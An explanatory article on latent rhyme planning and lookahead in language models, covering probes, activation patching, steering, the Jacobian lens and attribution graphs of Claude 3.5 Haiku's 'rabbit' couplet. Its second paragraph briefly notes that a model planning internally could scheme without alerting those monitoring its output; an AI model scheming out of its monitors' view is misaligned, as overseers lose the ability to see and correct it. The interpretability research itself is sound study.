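# Rhyme Planning and Short-Range Lookahead in Language Models

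## What would count as planning in a model that writes one word at a time?

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It adds each token to the text before producing the next. Developers train these models largely to predict the next token of existing writing, but researchers who study their internals have found cases where a model seems to choose a later word, such as the rhyme at the end of a line of verse, before it writes the words that lead there. They call this latent or implicit planning because it happens in the model's internal computation and not in any text that a user could read.

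How common planning is in language models depends heavily on how it is defined, and researchers have used the word for quite different findings. The definition matters somewhat in practice. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a model that can plan without writing the plan down could scheme without alerting anyone who monitors its output. They also warn that a loose definition would include models that don't plan at all.

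### From text to the next token

These models are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, and the split varies between models. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". A token's place in the text is its position. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and refines that vector through a stack of layers, several dozen of them in a large model. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. The hidden states can be pictured as cells in a grid, with a column for every token and a row for every layer.

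Every layer has two parts. The first, attention, lets each position take in information from itself and earlier positions, but never from later ones. The second, a feed-forward network, processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at each position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. When the model is writing, it chooses the next token using only the probabilities at the last position.

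This design allows a model to plan. When the model runs again on the lengthened text, the hidden states at earlier positions stay the same because later positions can't affect them. Whatever the model computed at the end of a poem's first line is therefore still available while it writes the second. However, *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) explains that information moves up a layer each time a later position reads an earlier one through attention. A representation that forms near the top layer thus leaves few layers in which later tokens can use it. The model can't pass information from word to word indefinitely, but it can return to an early hidden state or recompute the information from the text.

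### Improvising a rhyme and planning one

Rhyming couplets, pairs of lines whose last words rhyme, have become the standard test case. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) uses one whose first line is "She felt a sudden sense of fright". A model might continue with "and hoped that dawn would end the night". The last word has to rhyme with "fright", which appeared many tokens earlier, and the line leading up to it has to make sense.

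*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a model can reach a rhyme, improvisation and planning. An improvising model writes "and hoped that dawn would end the" before it has chosen a rhyme. At the last word, it looks back to "fright" and picks a word that rhymes with it and fits the sentence. A planning model has "night" represented in its hidden states before the second line begins, perhaps at the newline token that separates the lines, and it writes "dawn" and "end" because they lead to "night". A plan could also be vaguer, with the model settled on the rhyme family (all the words in "-ight") but not yet on a particular word.

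To tell whether a model planned a rhyme or improvised it, one has to look at its hidden states, because the finished couplet could have come from either process. A line about fear will often turn to darkness anyway, and an improviser would then find a usable rhyme at the end. Improvisation is also the natural guess about a system trained to predict the next token. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) started from that guess in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* when they examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, came to end a line with "rabbit".

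### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions. Suppose the text so far is *n* tokens long. The model is engaged in latent planning if it has an internal representation of some token or concept *t* such that:

- the representation causes the model to output *t* at position *n* + *k*, where *k* is greater than 1 (forward planning);
- the same representation causes the model to output a context that licenses *t*, meaning words after which *t* is a fitting continuation (backward planning).

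Requiring *k* to be greater than 1 excludes a trivial case, since any model must represent the next token in some form just before producing it.

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two terms but puts the causal requirement in a different place. It defines forward planning as forming representations at earlier positions that encode properties of a later "goal" token, and backward planning as using those representations to generate the tokens in between. Planning counts as *successful* only when the early representations help produce the goal token and the intermediate tokens make it more likely. The paper calls planning implicit when the representations are in hidden activations and explicit when the model writes them out, as when it lists its steps before answering.

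Under the definition in *What's the Plan?*, a representation of "night" that had no effect would still count as forward planning, though unsuccessful. Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, it would not count as planning. Their definition is better for comparing experiments because it distinguishes information that a model uses from information that it merely contains. In what follows, forward planning means forming an early representation of a later word that causes the model to write that word, and backward planning means using that representation to choose the words in between so that they lead to the later word.

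A model can plan forward without working backward from the planned word, as Hanna and Ameisen illustrate with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". When a model has read as far as "Texas", it may already have a representation of "Austin" at that position, and deleting the representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would be forward planning. But the next word, "is", follows "The capital of Texas" whatever the capital happens to be. Unless the "Austin" representation helps to cause "is", the model has retrieved the answer early and kept it, without working backward from it. When a model must write "a" or "an" before a noun it has not yet produced, however, the earlier word does depend on the later one.

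Other researchers require more than a link between two words. Sen Sharma and colleagues, who study models that write computer code, draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning. They look for internal states that a model commits to before acting, sustains while acting, and can realise by different means in different contexts. By that standard, a representation of "night" would count as a goal only if it could also produce a suitable line in another poem, with different words leading up to it.

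### Three grades of evidence

#### The later word can be decoded

The weakest evidence of planning is that a researcher can read the later word from an earlier hidden state. The usual tool is a probe, which *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes as a simple classifier trained to predict a labelled feature from a model's internal activations. For example, a linear probe for rhymes might take the hidden state *h* at the newline and compute softmax(*Wh* + *b*), which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The researcher fits *W* and *b* on a set of couplets, then tests the probe on new ones. If it predicts the upcoming rhyme word well above chance, that hidden state contains information about the rhyme.

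Some papers infer planning solely from the fact that later tokens can be predicted from a model's hidden state. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) treats this as a sign of forward planning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) concludes that models plan their reasoning "to a certain extent" because a probe's top five predictions include the right token more than half the time for each of the next two steps.

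A probe may be able to predict a model's future tokens even when the model isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the examples of a model that always outputs the same token and one that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of their future tokens, yet neither task requires a plan. Ma and Rui raise a further problem for couplets. If attention at the newline draws heavily on "fright", the hidden state there will contain rhyme information, and a probe will find it even if no later computation uses it.

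#### Changing the representation changes the later word

To find out whether a model uses what it represents, researchers change a hidden state and observe the effect on the output. In activation patching, they replace a hidden state with one from a run on a different prompt. Lincroft and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying a single hidden state from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run makes the model answer "Paris", that state contained enough of the difference between the prompts to change the answer.

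Steering adds a vector to the hidden state instead of replacing it. To push a couplet from rhymes on "sick" to rhymes on "pain", Maar and colleagues average the hidden states at one position over many lines that rhyme with "pain", subtract the average over lines that rhyme with "sick", and multiply the difference by 1.5. They add this vector to the hidden state at that position while the model writes the next line.

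A probe can predict a word the model will write later from hidden states that have little effect on that word. Hanna and Ameisen gave several models the opening sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. They trained probes on the hidden states at the end of the prompt to predict which of the four most common animals the model would name. On Llama-3-8B, the probes reached F1 scores (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer except the first. They then replaced the hidden states at that position, in all layers at once, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The models switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases and usually kept the original one. This does not rule out planning, since the models could hold relevant information at other positions, but it weakens the case for inferring a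 plan from a good probe score.

Even a successful intervention may not show planning. Suppose a researcher patches the hidden state at "fright" and the second line then ends on a different sound. A planning model would do this, but so would an improvising model that looks back at that position only when it reaches the end of the line. The same result at the newline is stronger evidence of planning, because the newline has no sound of its own to rhyme with. Ma and Rui call a position and layer a causally active planning site if patching it with a run that targets another rhyme substantially redirects the output towards that rhyme. Nainani and colleagues exclude two kinds of case from their counts, labelling them "can't say". In one, the later word is already in the prompt, so the model may simply be attending to it there. In the other, the intervention produces gibberish, so the word's disappearance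 is weak evidence of a plan.

#### The words in between change so as to lead to it

Showing backward planning requires evidence from the middle of the line. Maar and colleagues give an example from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", it wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two versions differ from the word after "above", well before the rhyme, and "bathed in a golden" leads up to "light" in a way that "where true joy will" does not.

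Planning requires that the earlier words lead toward the later one, as well as change when it is suppressed. Nainani and colleagues require that suppressing a representation of the later word change the next token and at least one of the tokens that follow, and that it remove the later word from the output. A model can meet these conditions even if its original words were not leading toward the later word, because almost any disturbance early in a sentence will alter what comes after. In one of the animal stories, the continuation introduced "a small, curious fox". The words before "fox" did not lead to it in particular since, as Hanna and Ameisen observe, a great many animals can be small and curious.

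Maar and colleagues test for preparation directly. They show the model the second line of a couplet without the first line or the final word, and have it fill in the missing word. If the model completes "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick" or another "-ick" word more often than it does after lines written for other rhymes, it is responding to something in the line itself. The poem's subject could produce part of this effect without any plan, since a first line about fright may lead to a second line about darkness, which makes "night" a likely ending. The comparison with steered lines is therefore stronger evidence, because the first line stays the same and only a hidden state differs. Even then, a vector averaged over many lines may carry some of their subject matter along with their sound.

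## Can upcoming words be read from a model's hidden states?

Before researchers looked for planned rhymes, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked in *Future Lens* whether the hidden state of a model that has read ordinary text up to position *t* contains enough information to predict the token at *t* + 2, *t* + 3 or *t* + 4. They knew of no earlier work devoted to the question.

The experiments used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers and about six billion parameters. In one example, the prompt is "Madison Square Garden is located in", which GPT-J continues with "New York City". At "in", the model only has to predict "New". It doesn't have to predict "York" until "New" has been added to the text. Finding "York" in the hidden state at "in" would mean that the model had information about a token before it needed it.

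### Decoding a single hidden state

Pal and colleagues' simplest method was to train a linear map for each layer. The map took the hidden state at position *t* and scored all 50,400 tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary, with the aim of matching GPT-J's own predictions at a given later position. In a variant, the map predicted GPT-J's final-layer hidden state at the later position, and GPT-J's output step turned that state into token scores. The two versions performed about equally well.

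The other methods used GPT-J itself as the decoder. The researchers ran GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and replaced the hidden state at the last position with the one copied from "in" at the same layer. Nothing in the unrelated prompt suggests New York, so if GPT-J then predicts "New York City", the information probably came from the copied state.

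Four generic prompts of this kind worked poorly. The information could still have been present, since a badly chosen prompt might fail to bring it out, so the researchers trained prompts instead. Each trained prompt consisted of ten vectors that took the place of tokens. The researchers left GPT-J unchanged and adjusted these vectors to make the later predictions from the run with the transplanted state as close as possible to those from the original run. They trained a separate prompt for each layer.

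Pal and colleagues took all their text from the Pile, the 825-gigabyte collection GPT-J was trained on, and included only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. They trained the linear maps on 100,000 token positions and the learned prompts on 10,000 of these, and used another 1,000 for testing.

### What "48% accuracy" measures

The learned prompts did best, reaching more than 48% accuracy in some layers. A prediction counted as accurate if the decoder's top token for the later position was also GPT-J's top token there, so the figure measures agreement with GPT-J's output, not with the original text. For comparison, the researchers used 900,000 documents from the Pile to build a bigram model, which predicts each token only from the one before it. It scored 20.1% at *t* + 2.

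When a learned prompt predicted the token at *t* + 2, Pal and colleagues had already added the token at *t* + 1 to the text, so the 48% is not the rate at which one hidden state reveals the token after next. In their example, GPT-J would be given "New" before having to predict "York". The linear maps were not given the token at *t* + 1, and in layer 14, where the learned prompts peaked, their predictions for *t* + 2 matched GPT-J's only about a quarter of the time.

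That quarter is a better estimate of what a simple decoder can get from one hidden state alone, and it isn't far above the bigram score. A linear map could reach it partly by learning common word pairs. For example, the hidden state at "in" must contain "New" in some form, and a map trained on enough text can learn that "York" tends to follow "New", even if the hidden state contains nothing about "York".

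Pal and colleagues suggest that the learned prompts reach information that a linear map can't, such as how to complete a long word. The intervening token and the training of the prompt could also account for part of the difference. Running a learned prompt with the intervening token but without the transplanted state would show how much. The paper instead compares the learned prompts with the bigram model, the linear maps and the generic prompts. The generic prompts also had the intervening token, but in layer 14 they scored no higher than 22% for any type of token.

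Many of the later tokens were easy to predict. About 18% of those at *t* + 2 were lower-case fragments without a leading space, which usually continue a word, and another 17% were punctuation. Accuracy at *t* + 2 also depended heavily on the probability GPT-J gave the next token, rising from 26% where that probability was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%. But long names don't explain the result. For names several tokens long, the learned prompts scored 44% at *t* + 2, 42% at *t* + 3 and 37% at *t* + 4, similar to or slightly below their accuracy on text in general.

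The learned prompts predicted later tokens best from the middle layers and the next token best from the last layer. Information about later tokens thus seems easiest to recover before the model's computation narrows to the next token. For example, given "Marty McFly from", GPT-J's hidden state at "from" yields "Back to the Future" in layer 25, three layers from the top.

The transplants are interventions, but they don't test whether GPT-J was planning. They change a run on an unrelated prompt, so they show what GPT-J can extract from a hidden state when it has little other information. In the original run, GPT-J can use "New" and the rest of the sentence to produce "York", so it might not use whatever the hidden state at "in" contained about that word.

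### How quickly the signal fades

*Future Lens* tested one model, up to four tokens ahead. Ma and Rui tested greater distances on three large open models, one each from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They had each model continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, always choosing the most probable token. For each layer and distance *k*, they trained a linear probe on 1,000 of the passages to predict the token the model would write *k* positions later, and tested it on the other 200. A prediction counted as right if the correct token was among the probe's top five. Their baseline was a unigram model, which predicts tokens from their frequency in the continuations, without using the hidden state.

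Probe accuracy fell steadily with distance in all three models. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than the word-frequency baseline in any layer. Each estimate used about 21,000 tokens and had a margin of error of roughly half a percentage point, so a small test set doesn't explain the result.

Ma and Rui ran this experiment as a control for their work on couplets, where the rhyme comes an average of eight tokens after the newline. Probes predict the rhyme far better than they predict upcoming words in this experiment, which suggests that the couplet results don't simply reflect what hidden states usually contain about words eight tokens ahead.

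The control doesn't rule out that models have information about text eight tokens away. The probes were linear, were trained on only 1,000 passages, and had to predict the token at an exact distance. A model's hidden state could encode an upcoming word but not its exact position, and a probe for the eighth token would then miss the word whenever it came seventh or ninth.

### Reading words without specifying when they will come

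A newer method, the Jacobian lens, is not limited to a fixed distance. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduce it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and use it mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They calculate how a small change to a hidden state would affect what the model writes, both at that position and afterwards, rather than training on later tokens.

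For each layer, they compute a matrix

*J* = E[∂*h*′ / ∂*h*]

Here *h* is the hidden state at some position in that layer, and *h*′ is the final-layer hidden state at the same position or any later one. Each entry in the matrix is a derivative: it gives the amount by which one component of *h*′ moves when one component of *h* moves slightly. The E stands for an average over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like that used in training. To read a hidden state, the researchers multiply it by *J* and apply the model's usual output step:

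lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*Jh*))

where *norm* rescales the vector and *W* is the matrix that converts final-layer states into token scores. The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary. At the top are the words that such a hidden state tends, on average across contexts, to make the model write sooner or later.

Two older methods are the logit lens and the tuned lens. The logit lens applies the output step directly to an intermediate hidden state, as if it were the final one. The tuned lens first applies a linear map trained to reproduce the model's next-token predictions. Gurnee and colleagues compared these two with the Jacobian lens on sets of prompts where they knew which unwritten word the hidden state should encode. In the poetry set, they read the hidden state just before a newline token. The tuned lens recovered almost none of the expected words, probably because it is trained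 to predict the next token. The logit lens recovered more, and the Jacobian lens substantially more still, even though it was the worst of the three at predicting the next token.

In one of their examples, Sonnet 4.5 completes a couplet that begins "The soldier marched into the night". The lens shows "fight" at the start of the second line, several words before the model writes it in "Prepared to face the coming fight".

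The researchers also tested whether the model used it. The lens assigns each token a direction in the hidden state, so they swapped the amounts of the "fight" and "light" directions and left the rest of the state unchanged. The line then ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". Because they made the swap at every position, the swap at the end of the line could have produced the new rhyme directly. The change from "coming" to "morning" is better evidence of backward planning, because it happens earlier and suits the new ending. Even so, "morning" goes naturally with "light", and adding more "light" to a hidden state might make the model more likely to write related words without any plan. The example is also a single couplet, and the larger tests of such swaps used factual questions, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. In those tests, the swap produced the intended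 answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5.

In another experiment, the model chose the later word itself. Seven prompts asked it to think of something from a category without revealing it yet. In the finished chat model, the item it eventually named was already at or near the top of the ranking at some point in the user's message. This was usually not true of the same model before it was trained as an assistant. Seven prompts is a small sample, and using the best ranking from anywhere in the message makes a positive result more likely.

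The Jacobian lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token, so it shows "phot" for "photosynthesis". Gurnee and colleagues therefore built an "oracle lens", in which a specially trained model proposes short phrases that together account for as much of a hidden state as possible. Applied to Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, it mostly produces phrases that resemble upcoming text. For example, after "for k" in a piece of code, it gives the likely rest of the line. At full stops and line breaks, however, the phrases often read more like comments on the situation, and continuations sampled from the same points contain no such comments. The phrases account for only about 31% of the variation in the hidden states, after their components are put on a common scale.

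A third approach, the natural-language autoencoder, trains one model to describe a hidden state in prose and another to rebuild the state from the description. These descriptions can express more than a list of words, but they may include details that the hidden state doesn't contain. Gurnee and colleagues gave an automated investigator either autoencoder descriptions or Jacobian lens readings and had it judge claims about a model's internal processing, including four about how a model planned a couplet ending in "rabbit". The investigator did about equally well on the couplet claims with either tool. This is weak confirmation, because the reference answers came from earlier work with autoencoders.

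### Why a readable word may not be a planned one

Hanna and Ameisen's counting model writes 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe trained to predict the number three steps later needs to find only the current number in the hidden state, because it can learn from its training data that 4 leads to 10. The prediction then comes from the probe, not the model. The same could happen to a lesser degree whenever one word makes another likely.

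This objection also applies to attempts to read more than single words. Dong and colleagues (2025) and Pochinkov and colleagues (2025) decode properties of whole responses or paragraphs from hidden states. Ma and Rui cite this work as evidence that some models hold information compatible with planning. Hanna and Ameisen object that successful decoding doesn't show that the model uses the information to produce those properties.

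A hidden state may also contain a later word because the information needed to predict the next token happens to be useful for later tokens. Researchers call this "breadcrumbs", as opposed to "pre-caching", where the model computes information that is useful only for later tokens.

The problem with the counting model affects the Jacobian lens less, because nobody trains the lens to predict later tokens. But a word the lens ranks highly may not be one the model is about to write. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" across a range of layers. The lens had correctly picked up something the model was representing, but the sentence contained no fruit, so "orange" was not an upcoming word.

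Even when a word that is readable in a hidden state does appear later, it may be readable because it fits the topic. In another experiment, a model read lists of 80 words from one category, such as animals. After just the word "shark", the lens already showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". Within the first few items, nearly the whole list was readable, including the words the model had yet to reach. The model had no way to predict which animals would follow. Its hidden states represented the category, which the lens displayed as many animal names. A test for a particular later word therefore also needs to measure how readable other plausible words are.

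A word may also be readable from the hidden states without being used in the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages that did not name the language they were written in. They asked the model to identify the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage or say whether it contained a foreign sentence. With a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" in all four tasks. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the hidden states, the model called the language French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed the foreign sentence. Across eight passages, the word was about equally readable in every task, but the swap reliably changed the answers only in the first two.

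This result is a particular problem for reading plans from a lens, because the lens is itself built from causal effects. Those effects are averaged over other texts, so they show that a direction in the hidden state tends to influence what the model writes, but it may not do so in the passage under study. Only an intervention in that passage can show whether it does.

A model can also use information that a lens fails to show. When Sonnet 4.5 continued text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens readings. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties didn't change where it broke the line. When asked how long a line was, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared at twenty positions. The same replacement then changed the answer to "65". The model must have been tracking line length in the first case too,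 in a form that the lens didn't pick up. An empty reading is therefore weak evidence that a model has no plan, especially when it comes from only one method.

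## How did Claude 3.5 Haiku arrive at the rhyme "rabbit"?

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues published a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed one couplet. The prompt was the heading "A rhyming couplet:" followed by the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Choosing its most probable token at every step, the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers traced the internal computations that led to "rabbit" and found that some of the most important ones took place at the newline, before the model began the second line. They then altered those computations to see what the model would write instead.

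### Replacing the feed-forward networks with readable features

The neurons in a feed-forward network are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This is probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons. One remedy is to train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the feed-forward network's output using a larger number of units, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers call these units features, and many of them respond to one recognisable concept, such as the word "rabbit". Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had earlier explored using transcoders to trace computations through a model.

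Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method. Each feature reads the hidden state in one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. For layer *l*, the transcoder computes

*a*(*l*) = JumpReLU(*W*enc(*l*) *x*(*l*))

*ŷ*(*l*) = Σ *W*dec(*k* → *l*) *a*(*k*), summed over layers *k* = 1 to *l*

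Here *x* is the model's hidden state, and *a* lists how active each feature is. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero, so most features are inactive at each position. *ŷ* is the transcoder's approximation of *y*, the true output of the feed-forward network. Training reduces the squared difference between *ŷ* and *y*, along with a penalty for using many features at once.

The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features across all layers, with an average of 235 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so the features left roughly a fifth of the variation in the feed-forward outputs unexplained.

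Replacing *y* with *ŷ* in every layer gives a replacement model, a rough copy of the original with readable parts. The copy is rough because errors in early layers compound in later ones. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacements for a small 18-layer research model. The best one predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a test set that excluded the easiest tokens.

The researchers therefore build a local replacement model to study one prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that this version preserves the original feed-forward outputs by adding the reconstruction error back to the reconstructions. The researchers also fix the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) at their values from the original run. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This agreement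 is built in, so it is not evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

### Tracing a word back to its causes

An attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the features active at each position, the reconstruction errors and the candidate output tokens. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the weight

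*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s* → *t*)

where *a*(*s*) is the activity of the source and *w*(*s* → *t*) is how strongly each unit of that activity pushes the target up or down. Because the attention patterns are fixed, these effects simply add up, and the total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges.

The researchers start from an output, such as "rabbit" at the end of the line, and calculate which nodes contributed to it directly. They repeat this for those nodes, working back to the words of the prompt. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the researchers can't trace contributions back past them.

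Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues score each node by its influence on the output along all possible paths. They take the absolute value of every edge, scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and compute

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

The first term covers direct effects, the second covers effects that pass through one intermediate node, and so on. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

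People then label each feature by looking at passages of text that activate it, and group features that play similar roles. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding one such graph takes a few hours, even when the prompt is only tens of words long.

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published, including the couplet, are successes, and they describe them as proof that a mechanism exists in certain contexts. Selecting successes doesn't make the finding about this couplet less likely to be true, but it does make the finding a poor guide to how often the model writes verse this way.

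Fixing the attention patterns also leaves their causes unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The graph shows that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that word. Likewise, a graph of the couplet can show that information passed from the newline to the end of the second line, but not why the model attended to the newline.

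### From the sound of "it" to "rabbit"

The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with one path for words that rhymed and another for words that made sense, meeting at the end of the line. A reader of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* on LessWrong found it shocking that they hadn't expected planning. One of the researchers replied that they had considered several hypotheses, and that planning hadn't been obviously the best one until they saw the evidence. Because they weren't looking for a plan, they were somewhat less likely to read one into the graph, which matters because the method depends on people labelling and grouping features.

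The path they found runs as follows:

- Features active on "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for rhyming with the sounds "eet", "it" and "et".
- The rhyme features activate features for words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit". These word features are active at the newline.
- At the end of the second line, after "starving", the word features contribute to other features that promote "rabbit" as the next token.

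The full graph also has groups of features for parts of the candidate words, such as an "ab" sound that matches "grab". Shortly before the output, another feature makes the token "rabbit" less likely and the fragments "ra" and "bit" more likely. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but they aren't sure.

The "rabbit" feature at the newline seems to be an ordinary feature for that word, the kind that is active when the model reads about rabbits. It could therefore have been active there simply because the first line is about grabbing a carrot. "Habit" is harder to explain this way, because it has nothing to do with carrots, but it does rhyme with "grab it".

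### Checking the graph against the original model

The graph describes the replacement model, which could differ from Claude 3.5 Haiku in important ways, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the 18-layer model and its local replacement in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew substantially over later layers.

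*Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, a later LessWrong post, describes one way such a graph can mislead. In a toy model whose true workings were known, cross-layer transcoders turned multi-step computations into sums of one-step computations. The graph then matched the model's behaviour but hid how the model produced it. The post also reports preliminary signs of this in real language models. If it happened with the couplet, the path from "it" to "rabbit" might have more steps than the graph shows, or different ones.

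To test the hypothesis, the researchers changed features in the original model. They had chosen the labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. However, part of what they measured was bound to agree with the graph. Their procedure fixes the feed-forward outputs up to a chosen layer at altered values calculated in advance. If the graph has an edge from a rhyme feature to the "rabbit" feature within those layers, suppressing the rhyme feature will almost automatically reduce the "rabbit" feature. Suppressing the rhyme features cut the activity of the "rabbit" and "habit" features to less than a tenth of its normal level, but for this reason the drop is only weak evidence for the hypothesis.

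The words the model writes are better evidence. They depend on later layers and positions, where the original model can behave differently from its replacement. If the "rabbit" feature were only a product of the transcoder, we wouldn't expect changing it at the newline to replace the rhyme with another suitable word. Lindsey and colleagues likewise regard effects on the output as their most important check. Such effects can confirm that the word features at the newline influence the ending, but not each step in the graph.

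### Suppressing or replacing the planned word

In the first set of tests, Lindsey and colleagues changed features at the newline but kept the second line fixed through "His hunger was like a starving", so only the ending could vary. They report that with no features changed, the model gave "rabbit" a probability of 81% and "habit" 19%.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features reversed this, with "habit" rising to 95% and "rabbit" falling to 2%. The model now usually produced a word that rhymed but fits poorly after "like a starving". When the researchers suppressed both words, the most likely endings were "crab, it" at only 7% and "rat" at 6%, followed by "bandit" and "savage" at 3% each. Several of these still echo "grab it", as one would expect if the model had lost its candidate words but not the rhyme.

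The researchers next suppressed the rhyme features and left the word features alone. The model switched to "jaguar" (35%) and "cobra" (21%), which are suitable starving animals but don't rhyme. When the researchers also injected a feature for rhyming with "ee", the leading endings were "chimpanzee" (42%), "flea" (10%) and "monkey" (9%). Changing the rhyme features affected the line's rhyme but largely preserved its meaning, which is good evidence that these features carry sound.

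Finally, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green" from a different poem. The probability was then 17% for "green" on its own, 14% for "gremlin green" and 10% for "rat's green". The model sometimes added a noun before "green" because "His hunger was like a starving green" makes little sense.

All of these tests required unnaturally large changes. To suppress "rabbit", the researchers set its features to −10 times their original activity, rather than to zero. To inject "green", they used 15 times the maximum baseline level. Ameisen and colleagues say they often need negative values to change a model's predictions meaningfully. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, so a moderate change leaves the rest working. But the need for such large changes could also mean that the features matter less in the normal run than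 the graph suggests. A setting of −10 does much more than remove "rabbit" from the newline, because it pushes the hidden state in the opposite direction, perhaps to values that never occur naturally.

### Steering at other positions

The researchers tested whether a strong push towards "green" would make that word more likely wherever in the text they applied it. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at different tokens, one at a time. "Green" became a likely ending only when they intervened at the newline.

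The planned-word features were active only at the newline, so there was little to suppress at other positions. Injecting "green" was the more informative half of the test, because that feature was absent from the original run and the researchers could add it anywhere. The injection failed at other positions, which suggests that the model takes the final word specifically from the newline. This failure is the study's best evidence against the idea that a strong enough vector would work at any position.

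The result could depend partly on how the researchers handled attention. Ameisen and colleagues describe keeping attention patterns fixed during interventions and in the graphs. If the researchers did so here, the end of the line could use information only from the positions it had used in the original run. The model might then have failed to use "green" at a position it would otherwise have attended to. The test would still show that the original run relied on the newline.

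A model that planned forward but not backward could also pass all the tests so far, by storing a few rhymes at the newline without using them until the last word.

### The change at "like"

To look for backward planning, the researchers traced a second graph from the word "like" in "His hunger was like". The graph contained the same "rabbit" features at the newline. Those features promoted a group of features for comparisons that end in a noun, and that group promoted "like".

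The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features and had the model continue from "His hunger was". It wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". The wording changes at the first word after "was", three words before the original rhyme. This change suits the new ending, because the line can call hunger a habit directly but needs "like" to compare it to a rabbit.

This is more convincing than Sonnet 4.5's change from "coming" to "morning" before "light", because "like" is a grammatical word with no special connection to rabbits. It is hard to explain why "like" depended on the "rabbit" features unless the model was writing towards a noun that needed a comparison. But the result covers only one word in one couplet, and the suppression was again at −10 times the original activity.

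### Rewriting the whole line

In the next tests, the model wrote the entire second line after each change at the newline. The researchers drew 500 samples per condition, letting the model choose among its probable tokens instead of always taking the top one. Lindsey and colleagues give these as the most common last words:

| Change at the newline | Most common last words |
|---|---|
| None | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22%, addict 3% |
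| Suppress "rabbit" | it 44%, habit 26%, regret 2%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | it 30%; gift, bit, hit, lift and swift 1% each |
| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 73%, sheen 3%, red 2% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme | blabber 5%, grabber 4%, bar 3%, lab 2%, ah 2% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme and inject "ee" | glee 14%, see 5%, be 3%, happy 3%, free 3%, bee 2% |

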